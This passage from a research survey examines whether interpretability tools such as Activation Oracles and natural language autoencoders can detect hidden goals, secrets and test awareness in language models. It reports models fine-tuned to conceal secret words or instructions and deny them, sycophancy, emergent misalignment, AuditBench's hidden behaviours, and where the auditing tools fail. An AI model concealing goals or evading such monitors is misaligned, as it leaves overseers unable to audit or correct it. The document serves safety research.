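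Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found the same thing with a different method. Their Qwen-32B model denied in its output that anyone had injected a concept earlier in the conversation. But when they converted the activations of intermediate layers into word probabilities, they could clearly see that the model had detected the injection, and this signal faded only in the last layers. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its sensitivity from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, with 0.6 percent more false alarms. The model also got better at identifying which of nine concepts had been injected, and the information in its answers rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification of nine equally frequent concepts would be 3.17 bits, so its reports were still far from complete.

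### What models learn to say about themselves

The denials matter for safety beyond this one artificial test because they arise from a difference between questions about the self and almost everything else on which researchers check explanations. Developers train their models in how to talk about their feelings, their wishes and whether they would mind being switched off, because users ask about these things, but nobody trains a model in what to say about its representation of Paris. If a model has learned a stock answer about its own wishes, its errors on that subject will all be in the same direction, unlike its errors in describing a city feature, which have no particular direction.

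The stock answer, "I have no wish to avoid being shut down", may be true. But Lindsey requires an introspective report to be grounded as well as accurate, meaning that it would have been different if the internal state had been different. A model that calls itself a transformer-based language model is right, but it would say so without inspecting its own network, because its training included that fact. The stock answer could be correct and ungrounded in the same way, in which case a model that did resist shutdown would give it just as fluently. The opposite answer is no more reliable. Fine-tuning on emotional language made models report thoughts that weren't there, and a model trained to express a wish to continue would presumably do so whether or not anything inside it corresponded to that wish.

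In the injection experiments, the question seems to trigger the habit, since asking about "thoughts" can bring a denial even when the concept is as harmless as pillows. An explainer that receives a vector and the question "What does v mean?" might avoid the habit altogether, which is one argument for that format. Or it might show the habit only when the vector's content concerns the model's own wishes. In that case, trained habits would cause selective failure without any intent to deceive. The existing injection experiments can't distinguish these possibilities because they don't compare content about the model with matched content about other things.

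### Training on the answers one can check

In 2023, before any of these experiments, *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, by the AI researcher Ethan Perez and the philosopher Robert Long, proposed a way to make models' self-reports more reliable. Perez and Long wanted to know whether a model has experiences or desires that matter morally. They accepted that current models' statements on the subject are nearly worthless, because models imitate human text and developers shape the answers. They proposed training a model on many questions about itself that have known answers, while avoiding or limiting any training that biases its answers to the other questions. If the model learns to answer by consulting its own states, the skill may extend to questions whose answers nobody knows. To judge whether this worked, they would check whether the answers stay consistent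 across contexts and between similar models, and whether interpretability methods support them.

This again extends a conclusion from features that can be checked to features that can't, this time for self-reports as a whole. It assumes that skill at self-reporting is general and that the model's habits don't interfere with it. The second assumption is already false for most commercial assistants, though removing the refusal direction suggests that some of the interference is reversible.

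Binder, Chua and colleagues tested the first assumption in *Looking Inward* (2024). They fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as whether their answer to a question would favour the short-term or the long-term option. They then trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model still predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, even after they deliberately changed that behaviour. This suggests it was drawing on information that the records didn't contain. But they failed to elicit this ability on more complex tasks or on tasks that required generalising beyond the training distribution.

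Researchers disagree about what the simple successes mean. Lindsey reports a counterargument from Song and colleagues, who found that models predict other models better the more similar they are, and that a model predicts itself no better than its perfect similarity to itself would explain. An explainer that works by similarity is still useful to an auditor, but it would be running the same network on an imagined prompt, and a network that conceals something could conceal it there too.

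Work on dispositions comes closer to goals. As Lindsey recounts, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices and found that the models then described themselves as risk-seeking, despite no training on such descriptions. Wang and colleagues got the same self-description when they instilled the habit by adding only a single vector. This is about as near as anyone has come to injecting a feature that drives behavior and getting a correct report of it. But a preference for risky lotteries is harmless, and neither group gave the models a reason to hide it.

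*Introspective Coupling*, a paper by Guo, Ruis and colleagues at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gives a further reason for optimism. They trained language models to explain the predictions of other, similar models. In many cases, the trained model's explanations fitted its own current behaviour better than the behaviour of the model it was trained to explain. When other training changed the model's behaviour at the same time, its explanations changed to match without new labels. This held for a range of tasks, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusal, even with some noise in the labels.

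This is nearly the ideal outcome for Perez and Long's proposal, because accuracy can spread to parts of a model's behaviour that nobody labelled. But the effect appears only if the explanations in the training data stay close enough to the model's behaviour throughout training. A researcher can ensure this for sycophancy by watching the model's answers. If a model has an objective that its behaviour has not yet revealed, however, the available labels would describe a model without that objective, and *Introspective Coupling* offers no reason to expect the explanations to become accurate in that case.

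Most training of this kind has used hints. A researcher adds a hint to an exam question, such as that a Stanford professor favours answer A, and the model has to state whether the hint changed its answer. In 2026 researchers extended the training data to surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations, using an AI agent that edited the prompts until it had isolated a cause. Models trained on these data to predict the effect of a given edit also improved on hints, which the data did not target. Open-ended explanations of why a model had done something improved noticeably only in the larger of two models, from 0.59 to 0.68 on the hint test. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the records of Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. This conflicts with Li and colleagues' finding that models have an advantage in explaining themselves, and the reason for the difference is unclear. If another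 model can do equally well from the transcripts, the training has taught models to read transcripts, which will be of little help with a goal that leaves no trace in them.

### The objection that models only notice irregularity

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that none of this yet establishes introspection. They require that the answer not be recoverable from the input alone, and that the report come from a representation about the model's own representations, not merely from the ordinary processing of a prompt. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector is unusually long would be accurate without meeting the second requirement.

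Concept injection meets the first, because the prompt contains no trace of the injected concept. To examine the second, Singh and colleagues added trials without injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's result, often classified these trials as injections. They also failed when the prompt offered "input manipulation" as a separate answer, with Llama performing near chance and Qwen mostly choosing "no intervention". Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual. They add that Llama would count as considerably more introspective than Claude if one took the original test at face value.

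The circuit that Macar and colleagues found is the closest thing to a reply, and Singh and colleagues cite it as a first step towards the evidence they want. Detection involves several stages and depends on more than one direction, so a simple push towards "yes" won't explain it. But the circuit adds up many weak signs that something is out of place, as an irregularity detector would also be expected to do. Macar and colleagues concede that simulated and genuine introspection are hard to tell apart, and they are uncertain whether better reports of injections would mean reliable reports of states such as deception.

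If a model detects injected concepts by responding to irregular activity, an auditor could not rely on that mechanism to reveal a goal that is part of the model's normal state. An injected vector for garlic stands out because nothing in the conversation calls for it. An objective that has shaped the model throughout training would be active in many conversations, and later layers would have adapted to it, so it might not register as irregular. A model could therefore be excellent at reporting injected concepts and still be unable to report its own goals.

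### Representations without words

All of these methods also assume that what a vector represents has a name. A result that Singh and colleagues obtained for another purpose bears on this assumption. In earlier work by Ji-An and colleagues, a model saw example sentences with labels that depended on its own activations along some direction, and it had to predict the labels of new sentences. It did well, which Ji-An and colleagues took as a sign of introspection. Singh and colleagues replaced the direction with an arbitrary one, made by training a probe on shuffled labels. The resulting labels still depended entirely on the model's activations, but they no longer matched any describable property of the sentences. Accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. Evidently, a model can be unable to report a quantity in its activations, even after seeing examples of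 its values, when no ordinary concept corresponds to it.

Lindsey's control experiments support the same conclusion. Opus 4.1 detected random vectors only when they were much stronger than concept vectors, and even then in only 9 of 100 trials. Reversed concept vectors, which have no obvious meaning, were about as detectable as the originals at a suitable strength. For both random and reversed vectors, the model's answers were words like "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", with no discernible pattern. Lindsey suspects that these answers are confabulations, while the detection itself may be genuine.

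A random direction is an extreme case, and the network may not use it for anything. A feature that shapes behaviour must at least affect later layers, but a disposition acquired in training may not match any English phrase. It might combine a little caution, a sensitivity to who is reading and a preference for certain tools, in a mix that has no name. Even a concept that has a name may go undetected. In Gemma, how strongly a vector promotes the name of its own concept predicted detection less well (a rank correlation of 0.37) than its position along the direction described earlier, and turning undetected vectors towards the nearest word didn't make them easier to detect. An explainer that has to answer in text will produce some phrase for every vector it receives. For a feature without a name, the best available phrase could be the topic it most often accompanies.

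## Activation Oracles tested on secrets and harmful fine-tuning

Concept injection adds a concept that the model hasn't been trained to hide. Researchers can come closer to a real audit by fine-tuning a model to conceal a fact they know, then checking whether a tool can uncover it. In December 2025 Karvonen and colleagues tested their Activation Oracles on such models. They had trained the oracles only on harmless material and models without secrets, so any success had to carry over from that training. The oracles mostly beat older tools, but on the hardest of the secrets they were wrong about four times in five.

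### How an oracle is built

An oracle begins as a copy of the target model. Its prompt gives the layer that the activations come from, then one placeholder token for each activation, then a question, for example "Is this a positive sentiment?" if the activations come from a film review. After the oracle's second layer, each activation enters by the formula

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where h is the oracle's own vector at the placeholder and v is the activation copied from the target. The added term points in the direction of v but has the length of h, so neither swamps the other. When Karvonen and colleagues replaced h outright, as LatentQA does, the vectors at the placeholders grew during training to 100,000 times their normal size.

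Because the lengths always match, one oracle can take vectors from any layer, or differences between vectors, without the search for a good strength that SelfIE needs. The formula also discards the length of v. This probably matters little for a whole activation, since the proportions among its features stay the same. But if v is the difference between two models' activations, the oracle receives a slight change at the same length as a drastic one.

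Karvonen and colleagues then fine-tuned the oracle on about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, it receives activations from a web page or a chat and predicts the words just before or after. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions about features such as sentiment, verb tense, named entities and whether a factual statement is true. The remaining 64,000 come from LatentQA and ask about the target's system prompt (its standing instructions), which might tell it to talk like a pirate. Only these examples concern how the model tends to behave, and the system prompt states that behavior openly.

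The activations in the training data always come from the original model, which has not been given a secret. The oracle is therefore a copy of a model with nothing planted in it, unlike the oracles in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), which start from a model that already conceals something.

### A secret word, a user's gender and a hidden instruction

Three of the tests use models that Cywiński and colleagues had built earlier in 2025. For the first, they fine-tuned twenty copies of Gemma-2-9B to play a guessing game called Taboo. Each copy gives hints about one secret word, such as "moon", but never says it, even when asked. Karvonen and colleagues asked each model for its word, copied its activations into the oracle, and asked the oracle what the word was. The oracle was right 21 percent of the time. The best earlier white-box method (one that looks inside the model),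 which converts intermediate activations into word probabilities, was right 4 percent of the time. The prompt doesn't contain the word, and the oracle was copied from a model that had never learned the secret, so a correct answer has to come from the activations.

The score depends heavily on which activations the oracle receives. An oracle trained only on the system-prompt questions scored 4.4 percent with activations from the whole prompt and 21.6 percent with activations from the single token that opens the assistant's turn. That choice made about as much difference as adding the other 936,000 training examples.

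Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, ran the same game with four oracles and got accuracies from 17 to 65 percent. One oracle, built on Qwen3.6-27B, was right 6 percent of the time with activations from halfway through the network and 41 percent of the time with activations from three quarters of the way through. Karvonen and colleagues had found the halfway point better for their secret-keeping models. For three of the four oracles, Torrielli and colleagues chose the depth with the highest accuracy. An auditor looking for an unknown secret can't do that, and might easily choose the depth with 6 percent accuracy.

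Accuracy also rose, more than doubling in the best case, when they gave the oracle a list of the twenty possible words and compared the probability of each. In free text, generic words like "secret" take probability away from the right one. An auditor looking for a model's concealed objective wouldn't be given such a list, but could draw one up and hope it included the right answer. When Torrielli and colleagues asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100, the ratings didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle's ratings were higher on average when its answer was wrong.

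In the second test, the target has learned from its fine-tuning data whether its user is male or female. It answers accordingly but denies having the information. The oracle named the right gender 97 percent of the time, or 99.5 percent with activations from only the last ten tokens. It was asked to answer "Male" or "Female", so chance was 50 percent. The oracle's training data included 48,000 questions about the gender of people in a text, so it had been trained on a very similar task. That can't be the whole explanation, because an oracle trained only on system-prompt questions reached 91 percent at its best learning rate, though only 65 percent at the second-best.

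The third secret is an instruction encoded in base64, a standard way of representing text as letters and digits. Llama-3.3-70B receives this instruction along with a request, and follows the instruction without revealing it. The oracle recovered the instruction 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier white-box method. Karvonen and colleagues hold that none of the three secrets can be recovered from the prompt alone. That seems less certain in this case, because an explainer that reconstructed the encoded string might be able to decode it.

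According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the hidden instruction is also the only test where the oracle didn't match or beat every other method. Black-box prompting, which needs no access to activations, could get the target to reveal the instruction. The most effective approach was to start the user's turn with words like "The secret is…" and let the target complete it.

For each of these tests, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions and used the one that did better on a separate validation set. All of the questions presuppose a particular kind of secret. For example, "What is the secret word in this text?" works well for someone who already knows there is one. An auditor would also have to ask it of models with no secret word, and would need to know how often the oracle named one anyway.

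### Models trained to give bad advice

The fourth test comes closer to testing a disposition. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B separately on risky financial advice, bad medical advice, and encouragement to take risks in extreme sports, producing six models. Such fine-tuning sometimes makes a model broadly malicious, which is called emergent misalignment. They mixed in an equal amount of ordinary chat to make the change less conspicuous.

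They gave the original and fine-tuned models the same harmless prompt, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and subtracted one model's activations from the other's over the first ten tokens. The oracle received these differences with the question "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" It had not been trained on this type of input. An agent based on GPT-5 read ten of the oracle's answers and, in some runs, also talked to both models before proposing what the model had been fine-tuned on. A second model graded the proposal from 1 to 5.

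The oracle's average grade was about 2. An earlier method designed for such differences got the same grade but, unlike the oracle, needed tuning over roughly a hundred trial runs. Both did slightly better than agents that could only talk to the models.

Under the rubric, a proposal earns 2 points for naming roughly the right topic, such as medicine or business, without mentioning that anything is wrong with the advice. It earns 3 for the right topic with a hint that something is off, or for stating that the model is misaligned. On average, the agent's proposals identified only the topic, such as finance. Karvonen and colleagues argue that 2 is close to the maximum, because only one of the six models showed any significant misalignment on general questions (18 percent of answers). That explains why no explainer could report general malice. But they also describe the models as still giving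 bad advice within their own fields, so an explainer could in principle have reported that the financial advice was reckless.

The distinction between topic features and driving features applies here too. A fine-tuned model differs from the original both in how strongly it represents finance and in what it does with the subject. The first difference resembles the topics the oracle was trained on, and we would expect an average of 2 if the oracle's accuracy carried over only to that difference. The test can't show that the second is unreadable, because it may barely have been present in the activation differences while the model was writing a joke.

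### What more varied training added

Karvonen and colleagues compared oracles trained on one, two or all three kinds of data. The full mixture did best in ten of the twelve combinations of model and test. To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, they also trained oracles on 400,000 examples, 60 percent of which involved predicting nearby words. On most tests these oracles beat those trained on 400,000 examples without that task, and training on the full million examples did better still. Training on more kinds of harmless material therefore made the oracles better at reading secrets, which is the best evidence in these experiments for a general skill that transfers.

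Dictionary features were the exception. Karvonen and colleagues collected about 45,000 SAE features whose descriptions had passed a check against the features' activity, and turned them into 180,000 yes-or-no questions. They also trained the oracle to predict the passages that activate a feature most. The oracle became much better at describing its own features. It barely improved on the secrets and the bad advice, and in some cases got slightly worse, so Karvonen and colleagues left the features out of the final training mixture. In this one attempt, skill at describing dictionary features, the usual measure of accuracy, carried over little, if at all, to planted secrets.

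Another test provides a rough harmless control. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of a hundred invented people, shuffling the facts so that they couldn't be guessed from the names. They then gave the target model only "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for her favourite food or sport. Although no one had trained these models to hide the facts, the oracles for the open models answered only about 14 percent of the questions correctly, up from 5 percent without training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35 percent correctly.

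For the open models, that is no better than the 21 percent on the secret word. Computing a transfer gap from the two figures would be rash because the tests use different questions and partly different models. The target models had also learned the invented facts unreliably, answering over 80 percent of open questions correctly but only about 55 percent of yes-or-no questions. Still, the comparison suggests that oracles have trouble with information a model has stored in its weights but isn't currently using, whether or not the model conceals it.

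### Rebuilding the text instead of reading the state

An oracle spends 60 percent of its training predicting nearby words, so it should be very good at text inversion, or rebuilding the input from an activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) describes a way to check whether text inversion is enough to pass a given test. A separate model is trained to rebuild the input, and a language model then answers the question from the rebuilt text, without receiving the activation. If this method scores about as well as the explainer, the text alone is enough to pass the test, so the test can't show whether the explainer read anything more from the activation.

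Karvonen and colleagues gave extra weight to single activations in the yes-or-no training because an oracle given activations from the whole passage could answer many of the questions by inversion, or recovering the text. The tests with the secret word and the invented biographies also rule this out, because neither prompt contains the answer. Inversion is harder to rule out for most questions an auditor would want to ask, because a model's reasoning about its situation usually leaves some trace in nearby text.

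In March 2026 three researchers applied the released oracles for Qwen3 models to a set of safety tasks, several of which they had designed to rule out inversion. The cleanest test compares identical words that the target model, Qwen3-32B, writes while in different states. The model receives a problem that is either complete (a swimming pool's length and width are given) or missing information needed to solve it (only the pool's area is given). While working on either version, it writes neutral phrases such as "No, because it's a". The researchers found 54 such phrases and gave the oracle activations from both versions.

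If the oracle had read the state, it should have answered differently, but it gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases and never correctly identified what was missing. When nothing was missing, it claimed 59 percent of the time that something was. A probe showing that the activations at those phrases carried the difference would make the result stronger evidence, but the false claims are confabulations either way.

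In a second task, the oracle had to explain why the target stopped and revised its reasoning. It gave a correct and specific answer about 10 percent of the time. After the researchers removed the cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text, about 5 percent remained, roughly 100 of 2,300. In 15 examples, they also edited the earlier reasoning so that the target revised for a new reason, but kept the words at the point of revision the same. Whenever the oracle correctly updated its answer, it was repeating a keyword from just before the revision.

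The most goal-like of these tasks was sycophancy. The researchers chose moral dilemmas on which the target answered A without a hint, but switched to B if the user hinted at preferring B, and then justified B without mentioning the hint. The oracle distinguished influenced answers from uninfluenced ones with an AUC of 0.60, while a probe trained on the same activations reached 0.77. (The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen influenced answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen uninfluenced one, so 0.5 is chance.)

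Neither figure is reliable. The researchers scored the probe on its own training data, which inflates its result. The oracle's figure comes from ten prompts with a hint and ten without. If each prompt contributed one score, the standard error is about 0.13, so an AUC of 0.60 is compatible with either chance or quite good detection.

Vague answers were a problem throughout. An AI judge classified 49.4 percent of the oracle's answers about 33 reasoning problems as vague or generic. An answer like "the model is unsure how to proceed" is seldom wrong, so it is hard to count for or against the oracle. Vague answers are particularly unhelpful for questions about a model's goals, because "the model is trying to give a good response" describes an honest assistant and a scheming one equally well.

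The oracle did succeed on some tests. Asked to choose among four options for what kind of revision was under way, it was right 66 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for a language model given only the text, but the test had just 15 questions. When the researchers weakly steered the target model towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before a reader of the output could, though its training data had included pirates.

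### When the explainer already knows the answer

Shared knowledge can look like transfer in another way, as the researchers found with topics that China censors. Qwen3 models contain a good deal of information about the 1989 massacre at Tiananmen Square, the persecution of Falun Gong and the detention camps for Uyghurs, but they either refuse to discuss these subjects or give false answers. This looks like an ideal test of concealment because the developers trained the behaviour into a commercial model, so no researcher had to plant it. One could have the model write a censored answer, then ask the oracle whether the model is hiding something, and what.

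The oracle for Qwen3, however, is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3 and learned the same facts in pretraining. If it answers that the model is hiding reports of organ harvesting, that answer may come from the activations, or the oracle may have recognised the topic and filled in the rest from its own pretraining. To tell these apart, the researchers asked the oracle the same questions without giving it any activations, and also asked an ordinary Qwen3 that was given only the text of the conversation.

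Both did about as well. On Falun Gong and the Uyghurs, the ordinary model with the text gave more detail about the censored material than the oracle with the activations. The oracle sometimes disclosed more without activations than with them, evidently because training on a million varied questions and answers had weakened the censorship it inherited. The oracle always distinguished sensitive topics from banal ones, but the text alone reveals the topic. With only three prompts, the comparison between methods is rough, but it is enough to show that a model can report concealed information correctly and in detail without using the activations.

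A score for an explainer should therefore be a difference:

gain = accuracy with the activation − accuracy without it

with the best text-only baseline in the second term. For the secret word the second term is close to zero, since the oracle never learned the word and could only guess. For the censored topics it is about as large as the first.

The secret word avoids the confound only because the oracle is a copy of the original model, and researchers planted the word in other copies. A goal that develops during a model's main training would also be in the oracle's weights. Even if it weren't, the oracle was trained on a lot of text about what AI systems are supposed to want. If asked whether a model wishes to avoid being shut down, it could give a plausible answer from general knowledge, and that answer would count as a success if the model did have such a wish.

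Anthropic's summary describes a subtler version, in which the target may have noticed several things about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to guess where users come from might combine the clues itself, so its answer would reflect its own understanding rather than the target's. With goals, this could produce a false alarm if the oracle inferred a motive from clues that the target had never combined.

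### Better oracles

In June, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) responded to these criticisms in *Building Better Activation Oracles* by changing the training in four ways. Most importantly, they replaced LatentQA's questions, which concern details of a prompt and, they suspect, reward guessing. Another language model now splits the target's written reasoning in two and writes questions about the second part. It chooses questions that are hard to answer from the text of the first part but might plausibly be answerable from its activations. They also trained on text the target had generated itself, supplied activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and doubled the injection strength.

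Bauer and colleagues built AObench to measure the effect. It consists of eleven tests, including Taboo, sycophancy and problems with missing information. On a scale where chance is zero, the original recipe scored 0.244 and the full new one 0.435. The new questions alone raised the score to 0.310. Specificity rose from 0.076 to 0.205. Hallucinations became more common at first, which they attribute to answers that made more specific claims, but the score for avoiding them later rose from 68.8 to 84.6 percent. They also report a significant improvement on a test that feeds in the same tokens from different contexts, the kind of control that the original oracle had failed in 53 of 54 cases.

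Bauer and colleagues also defend the original oracles on some points. On their own sycophancy test, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83. Oracles based on Qwen models tend to answer "No" whatever the question, so the signal appears only in the probability they give to "Yes". Bauer and colleagues think this explains the poor result from March. It can't fully explain it, because the March score of 0.60 was itself an AUC, but with so few prompts the two results hardly conflict. They also found that the original oracle explained revisions in reasoning much better with activations from the last 50 tokens (2.10 out of 5) than with only the final token's (1.26). The March researchers had supplied activations from a handful of tokens.

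Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and say that the new oracles still hallucinate frequently. Checking whether repeated samples agree helps. On Taboo, where 46.6 percent of single answers were right, they drew ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. This left 19.4 percent of the cases, and 94.3 percent of the answers in those cases were right. An auditor could use this filter without knowing the secret, but it guards only against errors that vary between samples. A stock answer, like those developers train models to give about their own wishes, would easily pass it.

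Oracles trained on narrow tasks matched simple linear probes but never clearly beat them. In one early run, a model trained to use the preceding text instead of the activations did about as well as the oracle. The researchers consider this result too uncertain to count as strong evidence. If the result held up, oracles would add little to reading the transcript when the explainer and the target are the same model, though they could still help if the target had since been fine-tuned.

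Newer training recipes continue in the same direction. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses one from Choi and colleagues that copies activations from every layer of the target into the corresponding layers of the oracle. Its training data is 37.5 percent questions about the user and 37.5 percent predicting nearby text. Most of the rest is predicting the target's replies, which brings the training closer to the target's own behaviour, but only to behaviour that researchers can observe and use as a training answer.

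### Which of these targets resemble a goal

By the definition used so far, all the planted secrets are goal-relevant in a minimal sense, because the models conceal them. But the oracle usually had to name only ordinary content, such as the word "moon" or a user's gender, which is as harmless as "city names". Karvonen and colleagues didn't score the oracle on whether it detected the disposition to withhold that content. In their main example, the oracle also describes the target's aim of getting the user to guess a word, but that aim is part of a harmless game, and the 21 percent counts only the word itself.

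The hidden instruction is more like a goal, since it determines what the model writes without the model disclosing it. But it comes with the prompt and lasts for only one conversation, and the model follows it only because it was trained to comply. Sycophancy and the habit of giving reckless advice are the closest to goals among the targets in these tests, because they are dispositions that show in behaviour across many conversations. The evidence on sycophancy is mixed, and on reckless advice the oracle, on average, helped identify only the topic.

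These tests can't establish that accuracy falls as the targets become more goal-like, even though the oracle scored 97 percent on gender and named only the topic when the target was bad advice. A disposition has indefinitely many possible answers, compared with two for gender, and the oracle was asked about it with an open question rather than a pointed one. Testing for the trend would require equally pointed questions about a disposition and about a harmless property that is just as diffuse, such as a preference for short sentences.

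In February 2026, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released *AuditBench*, which has more goal-like targets. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. The team trained the models not to confess and let an AI agent investigate them with various tools. The agent did better with an Activation Oracle than with conversation alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours, which put oracles among the two strongest white-box tools. The best black-box tool did considerably better, raising the overall success rate from 35.5 to 58.0 percent.

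White-box tools helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. For those models, five such tools averaged a 46.9 percent success rate, compared with 40.2 percent for conversation alone. The tools made almost no difference for models that had learned from demonstrations. A model trained on descriptions of its behaviour presumably represents that behaviour in words, which suits an explainer that answers in words. A goal learned through reward and practice might not be represented in words.

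Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this dependence on training more systematically in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven methods to give models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that the models showed the quirk about equally often. Activation Oracles' success still varied substantially by method. It was among the lowest for models that acquired the quirk during their ordinary post-training, the most realistic of the seven methods, and for models that learned it by imitating another model. The models have only about a billion parameters, and the quirks are harmless. But if a quirk is harder for an oracle to detect when a model acquires it more naturally, the 21 percent result on the secret word may depend as much on how Cywiński and colleagues planted the word as on the oracle.

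The information an auditor wants can still be present. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built probes that can distinguish false denials of a hidden goal from true ones when the visible text is the same.

Most of the planted properties may also be simpler than real concerns. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that such a secret is the same in every interaction, whereas a model's recognition of a test varies from prompt to prompt. An oracle can find a constant secret by detecting a trace that fine-tuning left in all of the model's activations, even those from unrelated text such as a joke about a barista. To report whether the model takes a particular conversation to be a test, the oracle would have to detect what is different about the activations from that conversation.

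## Reading whether a model believes it is being tested

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to describe the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 and try to find out whether the model took particular conversations to be tests. The descriptions suggest that it sometimes recognises a test without mentioning it. But the researchers had trained the NLA almost entirely on ordinary text and could check its accuracy only on claims about such text. Their conclusion therefore depends on that accuracy carrying over from harmless material to a goal-relevant feature.

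### Descriptions that let a second model rebuild the activation

An NLA is a pair of models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer is the explainer. It receives one activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes four or five snippets describing it. The reconstructor receives only this text and has to produce the original activation. Both start as copies of the target model, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. Training reduces the reconstruction loss

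L = mean of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation, scaled to length 1, z is the verbalizer's text and R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt at h. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / mean of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

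The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement. It writes sample descriptions, and training makes the ones that led to a close reconstruction more likely. This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text turned into gibberish while FVE went up.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text that broke off at a random point and listed what a language model would be "thinking about" there, such as an unclosed bracket, the genre, or the expected next step in a story. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning then raises to between 0.6 and 0.8. To check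 that the two models hadn't developed a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and found that FVE dropped only slightly.

About 95 percent of the training text resembles pretraining data, and the rest comes from transcripts of earlier Claude models. The summaries cover harmless matters like syntax and genre. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these summaries introduce unknown biases.

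The reinforcement stage gives some reason to expect transfer, because it needs no known answers and so can use activations whose content is unknown. If a suspicion of being tested is part of an activation, mentioning it should help the reconstructor, by an amount that depends on how large that part is. Suppose that such suspicions account for 0.1 percent of the variance across the training text (an invented figure). A verbalizer that never mentioned them would lose about 0.001 of FVE. At an FVE of 0.7, the variance it already fails to explain is 300 times that amount.

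*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* gives a measurement of how little a false statement costs. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a scoring model had to match each explanation to its activation among 40 candidates, and succeeded 95.0 percent of the time. After someone replaced one claim with a fluent falsehood, the rate was 94.9 percent. The falsehood increased the reconstruction's error by 0.06 degrees, compared with 23.86 degrees for an explanation of a different activation. The reason is geometric. The false claim shifts the reconstruction almost at a right angle to the error it already has. If that error has length e and the shift has length d, the new error is

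√(e² + d²) ≈ e + d²/(2e)

so a shift one tenth the size of the existing error adds only half a percent to it.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the general objection that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. An explanation can therefore have a high FVE when its statements about the topic are accurate but its statement about the model's suspicions is invented.

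### Errors about the text and errors about the model

NLA explanations contain many confabulations, or invented claims. To study them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text. A smaller Claude model then picked out the claims that could be checked against the text and judged how specific each was and whether it was true. General claims, such as that a passage concerns the records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, were true more often than claims about named people or exact quotations. Even the false claims were usually related to the subject. For example, one explanation named a Joseon chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

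The researchers also explained the last ten tokens of each text separately, and found that claims recurring across several tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from an explanation hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. They advise reading explanations for recurring themes and distrusting isolated details.

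These rules come from claims about the input text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that the results do not characterise claims about the model's cognition. "This is a test" is a theme, which counts in its favour, and it may well recur. Recurrence is good evidence only if errors vary from token to token. A verbalizer with a fixed tendency to describe any ethical dilemma involving an AI as a safety evaluation will repeat that error throughout the transcript.

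A true claim about the model may also appear only once. In one audit transcript, Opus 4.6 had to do a sum whose answer was 491, using a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took these references to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. A separate method for tracing which features influence an answer confirmed the account of the arithmetic. The researchers report no comparable check on the references to deception.

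*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found both patterns in Qwen3-8B. In the Taboo game, the NLA mentioned the secret word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. When the model had made up a fact because a tool was broken, explanations from anywhere in the invented passage were about equally likely to reveal the fabrication. An auditor who trusted only repeated claims would tend to catch the invented fact but miss the secret word.

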